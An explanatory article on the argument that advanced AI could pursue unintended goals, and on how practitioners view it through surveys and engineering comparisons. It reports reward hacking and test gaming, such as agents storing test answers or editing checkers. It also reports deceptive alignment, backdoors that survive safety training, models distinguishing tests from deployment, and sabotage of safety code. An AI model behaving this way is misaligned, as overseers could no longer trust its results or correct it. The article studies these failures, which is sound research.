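# How AI practitioners understand the argument that advanced AI could pursue unintended goals

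## The original argument and its premises

The misalignment argument holds that an AI system more capable than people could competently pursue a goal its makers did not intend, and that the results could be dangerous and hard to undo. The best-known versions, published between 2008 and 2019, are by Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist; Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) later restated the argument for the neural networks that now dominate the field.

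How well AI practitioners understand this argument is a separate question from whether it is right. Practitioners here are researchers and engineers who build, train or study AI systems and whose main work is not AI safety. The term covers a doctoral student in computer vision or an engineer who tunes language models at a large company, but not someone whose full-time job is testing models for deception, because that person encounters the argument at work. Most of the surveys and interviews that record practitioners' opinions date from 2022 to 2024.

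### Five premises and a conclusion

The founding writers cut the argument up differently. Omohundro listed behaviours, Bostrom defended two theses, and Russell compressed the whole matter into two numbered problems. Put together, their reasoning comes to this:

1. Capability: AI systems will come to plan and act better than people in most domains.
2. Specification: makers cannot reliably write down, or train into a system, exactly what they want.
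3. Orthogonality: a high level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone does not bring good values.
4. Instrumental convergence: most goals give a capable agent reason to keep running, gain resources and prevent changes to itself.
5. Correction: testing, patching or switching off may fail against a capable system with the wrong goal.

Conclusion: a highly capable AI system could competently pursue a goal its makers did not intend, with dangerous results.

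The capability premise is a forecast that the early texts mostly take as given. Russell's version requires only "the ability to make high-quality decisions", according to a November 2014 comment quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. He measured the quality of a decision by its expected utility, which is the sum of the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. A machine can become very good at calculating this sum even when the values are wrong, because the human designer supplies them.

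The specification premise is older than the rest. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (June 2016), Russell took it from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Russell had put the idea in mathematical form in a 2014 comment, *Of myths and moonshine*. If a system controls n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining n − k to extreme values. For example, a route planner that scores only travel time also controls, in effect, how hard the car brakes and how close it passes to cyclists. Hard braking saves time, which raises the score, and nothing is subtracted for the passengers' bruises, so the planner brakes as hard as the car allows. This doesn't happen to every ignored variable, because one that does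 not trade off against the objective has nothing pushing it to an extreme.

Designers can add the missing variables only if they think of them first. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the AI researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell said that current methods leave designers to work out the consequences of the incentives they set, and that many engineers had made mistakes. Dorsa Sadigh, another AI scientist, said in the same article that anyone on the street would say they want "collision avoidance" from an autonomous car. That request leaves out the need to travel, so a car that never leaves the garage would fully satisfy it.

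The orthogonality premise is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If this is true, a machine clever enough to understand what its makers meant would not necessarily adopt it as a goal. Bostrom (2012) argued for the premise in *The Superintelligent Will*, using the example of a brilliant agent that cares only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. His argument depends heavily on defining intelligence as only skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He drew support from David Hume's view that belief without desire cannot move anyone to act, but he did not rest the thesis on it. Even if there are moral facts that motivate whoever fully grasps them, an agent might plan superbly and lack the ability to grasp them.

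Bostrom noted that the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is logically possible and implies nothing about how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. He added that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values, but he wrote that before anyone had trained large language models on human writing. A practitioner could now dispute this second claim and still accept the orthogonality thesis.

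Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, set out to show that strange goals in AI systems are not harmless, by describing tendencies that advanced systems will have unless designers explicitly counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, was a chess robot. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so being unplugged scores very badly by its own measure, and it has reason to prevent that. It also has reason to acquire more computing power, matter and energy, because they would let it play better chess or more of it. Nobody programmed the robot to value survival or wealth. The same reasoning applies to Russell's later example of a robot that disables its own off switch so that it can fetch the coffee.

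Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to file their tax returns, though filing helps with almost everything else they want. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that reaching certain objectives raises the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He named five such objectives: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even a machine with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could go on using resources to recheck its count, if rechecking had no downside and nothing else would serve its goal better.

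Bostrom also listed exceptions. For example, an agent might alter its own goals to make its promises believable, and an agent whose rivals already hold the available resources may gain nothing by expanding. The premise is therefore about what "most goals" give an agent "reason to" do, and it does not guarantee what any particular system will do.

Engineers normally fix a misbehaving system or turn it off. The correction premise is that this may not work for advanced AI. One reason is that the system may act too fast for people to intervene. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener compared the operators of fast machines to a driver who notices the danger only when the car has already hit the wall. The other reason is that the system may resist correction. Omohundro argued in the 2008 talk that an intelligent system would treat any barrier to its goal as a problem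 to solve. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he added that a chess robot would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom argued that a system's good behaviour under one set of conditions is little evidence of how it will behave under another, since a machine that wants digits of pi may cooperate with people only while cooperation yields the most digits.

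Orthogonality alone shows only that a bad goal is possible. The difficulty of specifying goals makes a bad goal likely enough to worry about, and instrumental convergence is the reason a harmless-sounding mistake would lead to conflict with people. A skeptic can reject the argument by rejecting any one of its five premises. The conclusion is only that advanced AI "could" pursue unintended goals, which is compatible with a probability of one in two or one in a thousand.

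### What the argument does not require

None of the premises refers to consciousness. Russell explicitly set aside "spooky emergent consciousness" in a 2014 comment, and in 2016 he called Hollywood's idea of a spontaneously evil machine mind "just silly". In lecture slides on common misconceptions, he wrote that the argument needs to assume only competent decision making, and that it doesn't require armies of robots because an internet connection would be enough to affect humanity.

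The argument does not require malice either, for the same reason. Bostrom opened his paper by warning against reading human motives into machines. He borrowed an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the subject, who pointed to old magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if an insect would find her attractive. On this view, expecting a machine to hate people is the same mistake. The word "values" has also caused confusion. Russell uses "human values" to mean preferences in the economist's sense, down to which pizza to choose, as he explains in a passage that Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes. The argument does not assume that there is a correct morality for machines to learn.

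The argument also does not imply that present systems are already dangerous. The founding texts are about "sufficiently powerful" or superintelligent machines. Whether any existing system is close to that level is a factual question, and opinion on it has changed. In 2016, Russell thought there were probably decades to prepare. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many people now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, within a decade, and that a few believe it has arrived.

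### How developers train a model, and two ways to a wrong goal

Developers of current systems train neural networks, whereas the early examples suggest a programmer typing a goal into a machine. A neural network is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the procedure that sets them. The developers choose an objective, which is a quantity a computer can calculate. They run the network on an example, calculate how far its output falls short, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. They repeat this an enormous number of times.

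Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing, which leaves it able to continue almost any text, including abuse and nonsense. Developers then fine-tune it on human feedback. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model scores new answers from the language model, and a trial-and-error procedure called reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more common. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attribute a growing share of capability gains to techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

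A trained network contains no line of code that specifies its goal. If it has a goal, it acquired that goal through training, which can go wrong in two ways.

The objective may be badly stated. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw instead learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, and the human judges rewarded it because it appeared to be holding the ball. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated objective in a way its author did not want, or reward hacking when the objective is a training reward. Language models have similarly produced passages that the reward model scores very highly and human readers score badly.

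A network can also learn the wrong goal from a sound objective. In goal misgeneralization, it learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations. Ngo and colleagues also describe a toy environment in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers then made keys outnumber boxes, the agent kept collecting keys competently, even though it could no longer use most of them. Collecting keys had correlated with reward throughout training, and the training data contained nothing to distinguish that goal from opening boxes.

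The people judging the claw could have caught their mistake with a second camera. In the keys case, closer scrutiny of the reward would not have helped, because the reward was correct. This is one way a wrong goal differs from an ordinary software bug. Ngo and colleagues also distinguish goal misgeneralization from plain incompetence in a new setting, because the two respond differently to improvements in the agent. Suppose an agent plans with one learned model that predicts the results of its actions and another that estimates the reward. Better predictions make a clumsy agent less clumsy, but if the reward estimates are biased, better predictions also make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

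### From programmed maximizers to trained networks

Omohundro claimed from the start that his reasoning applied to any architecture, including neural networks. But his argument relied on self-improvement. He reasoned that a system able to rewrite itself would turn its preferences into an explicit utility function, which scores every outcome, and then protect that function. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* similarly supposes, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), that programmers could give a superintelligence stable and overriding final goals. An engineer who trains neural networks might fairly reply that none of the systems they work with appears to have such goals.

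Ngo, then at OpenAI, and his co-authors at Berkeley and Oxford took the complaint seriously. They observed that most earlier writing used abstract concepts from classical AI and had little connection to modern methods. They instead assumed that developers would build AGI by pretraining and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, and asked what might follow.

Their version needs no explicit utility function. They say a network has a goal if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will bring about some favoured set of outcomes. Training favours the goals that correlate most consistently with reward, which may not be the intended ones. For example, human judges with false beliefs will reward convincing answers over true ones. The network can even learn to pursue the recorded score itself. Omohundro described a version of this problem in 2008, in which a chess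 robot told to maximize its win counter could simply increment the counter. He proposed defining the goal in terms of what one wants to happen in the world. Nobody writes the definition of a trained network's goal, so this solution can't be applied directly.

The orthogonality premise changes too. A very capable model may well understand what its developers want, but Ngo and colleagues argue that understanding the intended goal is not the same as having it. They note that an optimization procedure, not the model, selects the model's goals, and that it selects for low error and simplicity.

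The premise about correction changes most, because a system can now defeat correction during training. The argument supposes that a model acquires situational awareness, the ability to use facts about itself and its circumstances, such as what its supervisors look for. It also supposes that the model has picked up a long-range goal its supervisors would reject. If the model pursues that goal openly, training will alter it, whereas if it behaves well, its supervisors are more likely to trust and deploy it, and training is less likely to change its weights. The reward for good behaviour strengthens whatever produced that behaviour, so the unwanted goal survives. Once the model detects that training is over, it no longer has that reason to behave. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Cruder misbehaviour raises a related problem, since penalising the cases that supervisors catch also rewards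 the cases too subtle for them to notice.

Ngo and colleagues provided evidence for only some parts of this argument. In the later revision of their paper, they report that a GPT-4 model from March 2023 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about such things as its own architecture and training. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers deliberately trained language models to behave well before a certain date and badly after it, and found that this behaviour often survived safety training in the largest models. The experiment is evidence that safety training can fail to remove such a pattern, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

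Proponents of instrumental convergence point to a mathematical result by Turner and colleagues, who define the power of a situation as its average value across many reward functions. They prove that, in a wide class of environments, optimal behaviour for randomly chosen rewards tends towards high-power situations. Suppose an agent has one button that leads to shutdown and another that leads to a choice among ten other outcomes. If all eleven outcomes are given random values, shutdown is the best only one time in eleven. However, the result depends on the rewards being random, and training does not select goals at random.

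Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning is "pre-formal" and that how much existing networks plan towards internal goals is an open question. On this point, their argument requires only that such planning will become much more extensive.

By 2026 one part of the correction premise was no longer conjecture. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes reliable safety testing before release harder. Their report drew on more than 100 experts and on nominees from over 30 countries. A model can do both things without having a hidden long-term goal, but practitioners can rely less on testing to reveal a wrong goal than they could in 2022. The report lists loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside ordinary unreliability and separately from malicious use, which is consistent with the older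 argument's point about malice.

### Knowing, accepting and prioritizing

A practitioner who dismisses the argument may not know it, may think it invalid or think one of its premises false, or may accept it but consider other problems more pressing. Writers on both sides have tended not to distinguish these cases.

Russell's 2014 comment appeared in an online discussion on Edge.org. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had long promoted the argument, replied in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that some participants had fallen for common misconceptions and had probably not had time to read Bostrom's book. MIRI also allowed that some of them might be answering arguments they had heard from other people, in which case they could be right about those arguments without having addressed Bostrom's.

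Some people who reject the argument are familiar with it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled audience members who stood up, red in the face, to object after hearing him explain the reasoning. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University website, shows an understanding of Omohundro's claim but rejects his conclusion. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves that its designers defined, so the goal cannot give the program a reason to do anything outside that space.

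Russell's position also shows that someone can accept the argument without being alarmed by it. In 2016 he held that the problem was real, that solving it well enough seemed "feasible but not easy", and that there was probably time. A colleague who fully agreed with him could have kept working on speech recognition in good conscience. If a survey had asked how worried they were, that colleague might well have given the same answer as someone who had never heard of Omohundro.

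## How an unintended goal differs from a software bug

An engineer who calls something a bug usually assumes that the program departs from a specification, and that someone can reproduce the fault, trace it to particular lines, and fix it for good by changing them. The engineer also usually assumes that more testing leaves fewer faults. If a wrong goal in an AI system were a bug of this kind, the correction premise would be much weaker, because the normal remedies would work.

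Two essays for general readers argue that these expectations fail for AI. In *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, Boyd Kane (2025) lists five beliefs that he considers true of ordinary programs but false of systems like ChatGPT. In *AI is not software*, David Manheim (2024) argues that a trained model is a different kind of thing from the software that runs it. Neither author accuses engineers of the mistake. Manheim thought that technical people already widely understood his point, and Kane wanted to close a gap between experts and everyone else. Both essays are mainly about how people build and repair AI systems, not about goals, so an engineer could agree with both and still doubt the misalignment argument.

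### Which of an engineer's expectations hold

A trained model has one exact specification, its training objective, but no specification of the behaviour people want from it. Manheim observes that developers don't start from a list of features or write tests in advance for the right answers. Instead, they usually test the finished model on benchmarks designed for people. Kane grants that developers can meet narrow, testable requirements, such as writing English, but says they can't meet a global one, such as never telling a user to commit a crime. A model can therefore do something nobody wants without violating any written specification.

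Engineers can still reproduce a fault, but as a rate instead of a single event. Kane concedes that exactly the same prompt can produce exactly the same response, but most companies add some randomness, and a stray question mark can change the answer a great deal. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that cheated on 96% of arithmetic problems when it always chose the most probable next word and on 85% when it chose more randomly, rates high enough for an engineer to study the fault.

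An unintended goal is much harder to trace to its source than a software bug. Kane attributes almost all bad behaviour to the training data, and he calculates that a person would need more than 85,000 years to read one popular dataset of about 11 trillion words. He concludes that developers can only guess which data caused a given mistake. That conclusion is too strong when developers control a small dataset. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, about 1.2% of some 15,600 training examples contained cheating, and when the researchers removed those examples before training, cheating stayed near zero. But they could check every example against exact arithmetic, which nobody can do for most of a language model's training data.

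Fixing an unintended goal also differs from patching a bug, because there are no lines of code to edit. Developers instead train the model further or change the instructions it receives. Kane points out that if the odd behaviour then stops, they know only that it has stopped for the prompts they tried. More testing still finds faults, but it provides less assurance when models can distinguish tests from real use. If developers train or select a system on its test results, those tests are no longer an independent measurement.

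Kane admits in a note that his claims about ordinary software don't hold for distributed systems and parallel code. Engineers who work on these already deal with faults they can't reliably reproduce or trace, so for them much of the contrast with AI is a matter of degree. The contrast so far also isn't specific to goals, since a model that misspells a rare surname may be just as hard to diagnose and fix as one with a dangerous aim.

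Part of the dispute over Manheim's essay *AI is not software* was about the word "software". Commenters replied that programs normally contain both instructions and data, and that a model's weights are data. In *Technologies and Terminology*, Manheim conceded that he had misstated his case and adopted one commenter's comparison, that an AI system is software in roughly the way that a human being is chemistry. The description is true, but chemistry is seldom a useful way to explain what someone did.

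### An invented coding task

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs with little supervision, for a function that prices orders. Orders of ten or more items get a discount. The agent can see 20 tests. The company will later judge the function on 200 hidden tests that apply the same rules to other orders.

The agent might introduce a software bug, such as an off-by-one error that gives the discount only to orders of more than ten items. One visible test and ten hidden tests involve exactly ten items, so the function passes 19 of 20 visible tests and 190 of 200 hidden tests, or 95% of each. The engineer finds the mistake from the visible failure and changes one symbol, after which the function passes every test.

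Now suppose the company has the agent write many versions and keeps whichever passes the most visible tests. One version uses pricing rules that contain some mistakes. It passes 18 of the 20 visible tests and would pass 180 of 200 others. Another version has no pricing rules. It stores the 20 visible orders with their correct prices and returns zero for anything else, so it passes all 20 visible tests and would pass none of the 200. The company's rule selects this second version. This is specification gaming, and adding more stored answers would not fix it. The company should instead change the checker to generate new orders for every round of testing, so that the second version fails and the first is kept.

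The fault could instead be in the agent's weights. Suppose that every checker in its training was thorough, so that only working programs earned reward. An agent that aimed to write working programs would have earned the same rewards as one that aimed to satisfy the checker, and training happened to produce the second. The pricing function is easy, so this agent writes it correctly and passes 20 visible tests and 200 hidden ones. Its next task is to calculate shipping charges for forty countries. A correct program is hard to write, and 20 tests cover few of the possible orders, so the agent stores the answers and passes all 20 visible tests but none of the hidden ones. When the engineer bans stored answers, the agent writes formulas that fit the 20 visible orders but only 50 of the hidden ones. This is goal misgeneralization. Retraining might replace the aim, or it might only teach the agent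 to avoid the methods the engineers have caught, and the visible score would be 20 either way.

| Failure | Where the fault lies | Visible tests passed (of 20) | Hidden tests passed (of 200) | Scores after a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software bug: off-by-one error | One line of the program | 19 | 190 | 20 and 200, after changing one symbol |
| Specification gaming: stored answers | The rule for choosing a program | 20 | 0 | 18 and 180, after using fresh test orders |
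| Goal misgeneralization: aim of satisfying the checker | The agent's weights | 20 on both jobs | 200 on the easy job, 0 on the hard one | 20 and 50 on the hard job, after banning stored answers |

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of an agent storing answers to pass tests. The study gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests that each checked one feature and hidden tests that combined features. One task was to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. An agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones.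 The search procedure dropped it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but failed when combined, like a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores. Khalifa and colleagues note that code with ordinary programming errors can also pass visible tests and fail hidden ones, so they look for signs of an exploit in the code itself. This stricter usage seems better, particularly because Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, as one would expect if much of the gap came from incompetence.

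An engineer would naturally respond to the compiler by writing more and better tests. When Zhao and colleagues showed the agents tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 percentage points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points. Clearer requirements may also help. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that three commercial coding agents cheated far more often on ambiguous problems than on unambiguous ones, although only nine problems were ambiguous.

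Some evidence also suggests that a habit of cheating can carry over from one task to another. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic task, the model could edit the file that checked its answer, and one model with 7 billion weights learned to make the check always succeed. The researchers then gave it ordinary programming problems. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, 3% showed cheating before the arithmetic training and 38% did afterwards. It also cheated in a different way, by copying expected answers into its programs. Penalizing detected cheating during the arithmetic training reduced the 38% to 15%, so the patch partly worked even on problems outside that training. This isn't goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the original reward was exploitable. The researchers don't attribute a hidden agenda to the model, and write that a loophole is enough to produce this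 behavior.

### The reversed sign

Some failures are hard to classify as either a bug or an unintended goal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an accident that happened while OpenAI researchers were training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings. One task was to continue a piece of text in a positive tone. The training was supposed to maximize roughly r − βD, where r is the predicted human rating, D measures how far the model has drifted from the original GPT-2, and β sets how heavily drift is penalized. The penalty keeps the model writing natural language.

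While reorganizing the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the drift penalty. Training therefore maximized −r − βD, where r is the reward and D is the drift, which favored the worst-rated text that was still natural language. The researchers had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit material, and the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and found out only when it had finished.

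The cause was a software bug by any engineer's standard, since the code departed from a clear specification and the fix was to correct a sign. But the resulting model competently optimized the opposite of what its makers wanted. "Bug" describes the cause of the failure, while "unintended goal" describes the system's resulting behavior. A practitioner who says that a misbehaving model had a bug may therefore be right, but that doesn't contradict the misalignment argument. Correcting the code also wouldn't have corrected the finished model, because the bad objective had already shaped its weights. The researchers would have had to retrain it or go back to an earlier copy.

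The same project also produced a failure that was not caused by a bug. The researchers trained models to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, and told the raters to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. After training on 60,000 ratings, the model copied 98% of the sentences in its news summaries whole from the article, and 71% of those in its Reddit summaries whole from the post. The raters preferred these summaries to the human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. Correcting the code could not fix this, because the code had no error. The researchers blamed the quality of their data and planned to collect the ratings in batches, which would make them easier to check.

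### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security holes. The trained model wrote insecure code, as intended. It also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, including talk of harming people and taking over the world. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour across unrelated subjects.

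The rate depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material. Since the educational code was also insecure, this suggests that the effect depends on what the examples imply about the author's purpose, though researchers still disagree about the cause.

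Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. In each of two runs, they trained every open model separately on secure and insecure code, then compared how the two versions completed 240 sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1, a large model, wrote that it would end the friendship. After training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights.

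They also found that stopping training sooner, a remedy familiar to engineers, could prevent the wider misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding task after 8 of the 40 training steps, before the wider misalignment appeared. On this evidence, they call emergent misalignment an avoidable product of overtraining. Their medical experiment limits that conclusion, because all 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this while keeping 90% of the task performance. Some of this misalignment may be the trained behaviour itself rather than a wider change, since questions about harm and safety are close in subject to medical advice.

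Other training material has stronger effects than insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers outside the training subject at rates of 27% after medical or sports training and 35% after financial training. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) applied 13 datasets to eight open models and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. On average across the models, insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's original eight questions, but it increased discriminatory answers by 18% of the maximum possible increase. Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, the shift was 57% of the maximum possible in one model and 0.1% in another. These differences had no clear relation to model size, although none of the models was as large as the two in which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent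 effect. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they warn that the most affected model had also lost some general ability.

It is harder to judge whether a repair worked than to detect the misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common repairs: mixing harmless examples into the training data, training the model afterwards on good behaviour, and explicitly instructing it to behave badly during training so that it behaves well once the instruction is removed. After any of them, a model could look repaired on standard questions but still show the misalignment in certain contexts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication in which stopping training early removed the misalignment from one model but only suppressed its expression in another. These findings support Kane's claim that a developer can't be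 sure a retrained model is fixed.

In emergent misalignment, the training does what its code specified, so the cause is not a coding error. It isn't clearly specification gaming either, because the models found no loophole in an objective. It is probably closest to a regression in ordinary engineering, where changing one part of a program breaks another, except that a network has no separate parts for the engineer to isolate. These experiments also don't show that the models had goals. Most measure what a model writes in reply to a single prompt, and a model can write about seizing power without planning to seize it.

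### What an engineer can reply, and what the original argument adds

Engineers have dealt with versions of most of these problems before. Customers forget to state requirements, security teams assume that attackers are looking for whatever the designers overlooked, and large systems fail when parts that each passed their tests interact. An engineer can fairly say that the profession has never had complete specifications and has learned to build reliable things anyway.

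A commenter on *AI is not software* developed this reply in detail. Every component has some chance of failing, so engineers duplicate the important ones. The commenter's example was Tesla's Cybertruck, which has two steering motors with separate controllers and power supplies. If each set failed independently on one drive in 10,000 (an invented figure), both would fail together on one drive in 100 million. The commenter proposed treating an AI model as another unreliable component. Engineers would measure its error rate, compare its outputs with those of other models, and surround it with ordinary software that takes over when the risk is high. They would also freeze its weights and restrict the messages it could receive. The commenter found it hard to see how such a system could threaten humanity.

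Manheim answered that such a system constrains the AI without controlling it, and he doubted that developers build so carefully. Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if the failures are independent, and models trained on similar material may fail in similar ways. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, deception averaged over the same datasets rose in seven of the eight models by at least a third of the maximum possible increase. Three such models checking one another would provide less protection than three steering motors. The reply is much stronger for a car or a surgical robot, where engineers can limit what the model does, than for a coding agent whose users want it to work for hours without them.

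The original argument adds to this engineering picture that a system with a wrong goal keeps its competence, so it may give no sign of failure. The reversed-sign model wrote natural language, and the false compiler had nearly perfect visible scores. A forgotten requirement in ordinary software may also do no harm for years, until someone needs it, whereas an optimization procedure that keeps the highest-scoring version will tend to find any shortcut that raises the score. Security engineers know this problem well, but they usually expect an attacker to search for the flaw, while in the compiler task the developers' own procedure did so.

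Unlike a software bug, an unintended goal may also give the system a reason to resist repair. A steering motor gains nothing by hiding a fault, so this difference has no real precedent in engineering, and it also has the weakest evidence. Misalignment has survived retraining, but that doesn't show that the model did anything to protect itself. The closest result comes from Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), cited by Khalifa and colleagues. Versions of Claude learned to cheat on coding tasks and went on to sabotage safety-related code in unrelated settings. A practitioner could accept the specification premise, that optimization finds the gaps in almost any specification, and still reject the correction premise because they think engineers will be able to repair what it produces.

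## Large surveys: answers to the argument and answers to an open question

Two surveys, each of several thousand AI researchers, seem to give conflicting results on how seriously practitioners take the misalignment argument. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, showed researchers a summary of Russell's version of the argument and asked whether it described an important problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 54% called the problem very important or put it among the most important in the field. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4.0% of the answers concerned alignment and control, and 3.4% concerned existential risk, meaning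 a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

### How AI Impacts runs its surveys

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times, in 2016, 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For the 2023 survey, it looked for email addresses for everyone who had published the year before at any of six leading conferences and journals. It offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses. The 2022 survey covered only two of those conferences and received 738. Where Grace and colleagues checked, researchers from those two conferences had very similar opinions to the full 2023 sample, so the wider pool probably didn't change the results much.

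The fourth survey came out in September 2026, 21 months after people answered it. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, 2,052 people responded, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

Most of these respondents are practitioners, not safety specialists. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. She treats that as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts shows most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which means that far fewer than 2,778 people answered any one of them.

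### Russell's argument as a survey question

AI Impacts first summarized the argument in Russell's 2014 comment. The gist was that a very capable system delivers "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". AI Impacts then asked whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on this problem today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard it is compared with them.

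In 2023, 41% of respondents said the problem the argument describes was very important, and another 13% said it was one of the most important in the field. 36% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, and 21% thought it was much harder. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

These three answers can be consistent. A researcher may think a problem is important but far off, or so hard that a year's work on it would achieve little. Respondents to the same survey gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, more than two decades later. AI Impacts did not ask for reasons, so interviews are a better source for them.

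The 54% is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The claim about getting what you ask for is nearly identical to the specification premise. An engineer who has watched a coding agent hard-code the answers to its tests could choose "very important" for that reason alone, without believing that a system would seek resources or resist repair. A respondent could also think the problem is important but the argument is unsound.

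Respondents had also just read a summary of the argument, so even someone new to it could have quickly found it sensible. The result therefore measures how many researchers agree with the argument after reading it, but not how many could have explained it beforehand.

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent". More than half of a different random group thought Russell's problem very important. Grace and colleagues suggest that the respondents asked about misunderstandings may have had the general public in mind. If so, a researcher could consider the technical problem very important and still attribute much of the public's fear to misunderstanding.

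### Support for the separate premises

In 2023, about 650 respondents judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. 82.3% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69.1% thought it likely or very likely that some would frequently surprise people. Both results fit the specification premise. Respondents rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely trait, and it was the only one whose median answer was below an even chance.

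This much doubt is notable because a single advanced system that sought power would have met the question's condition, and respondents could allow for twenty years of progress. Grace and colleagues point out that power-seeking is central to one well-known argument for extinction-level danger from AI. The respondents seem to accept the original argument's specification premise much more readily than instrumental convergence.

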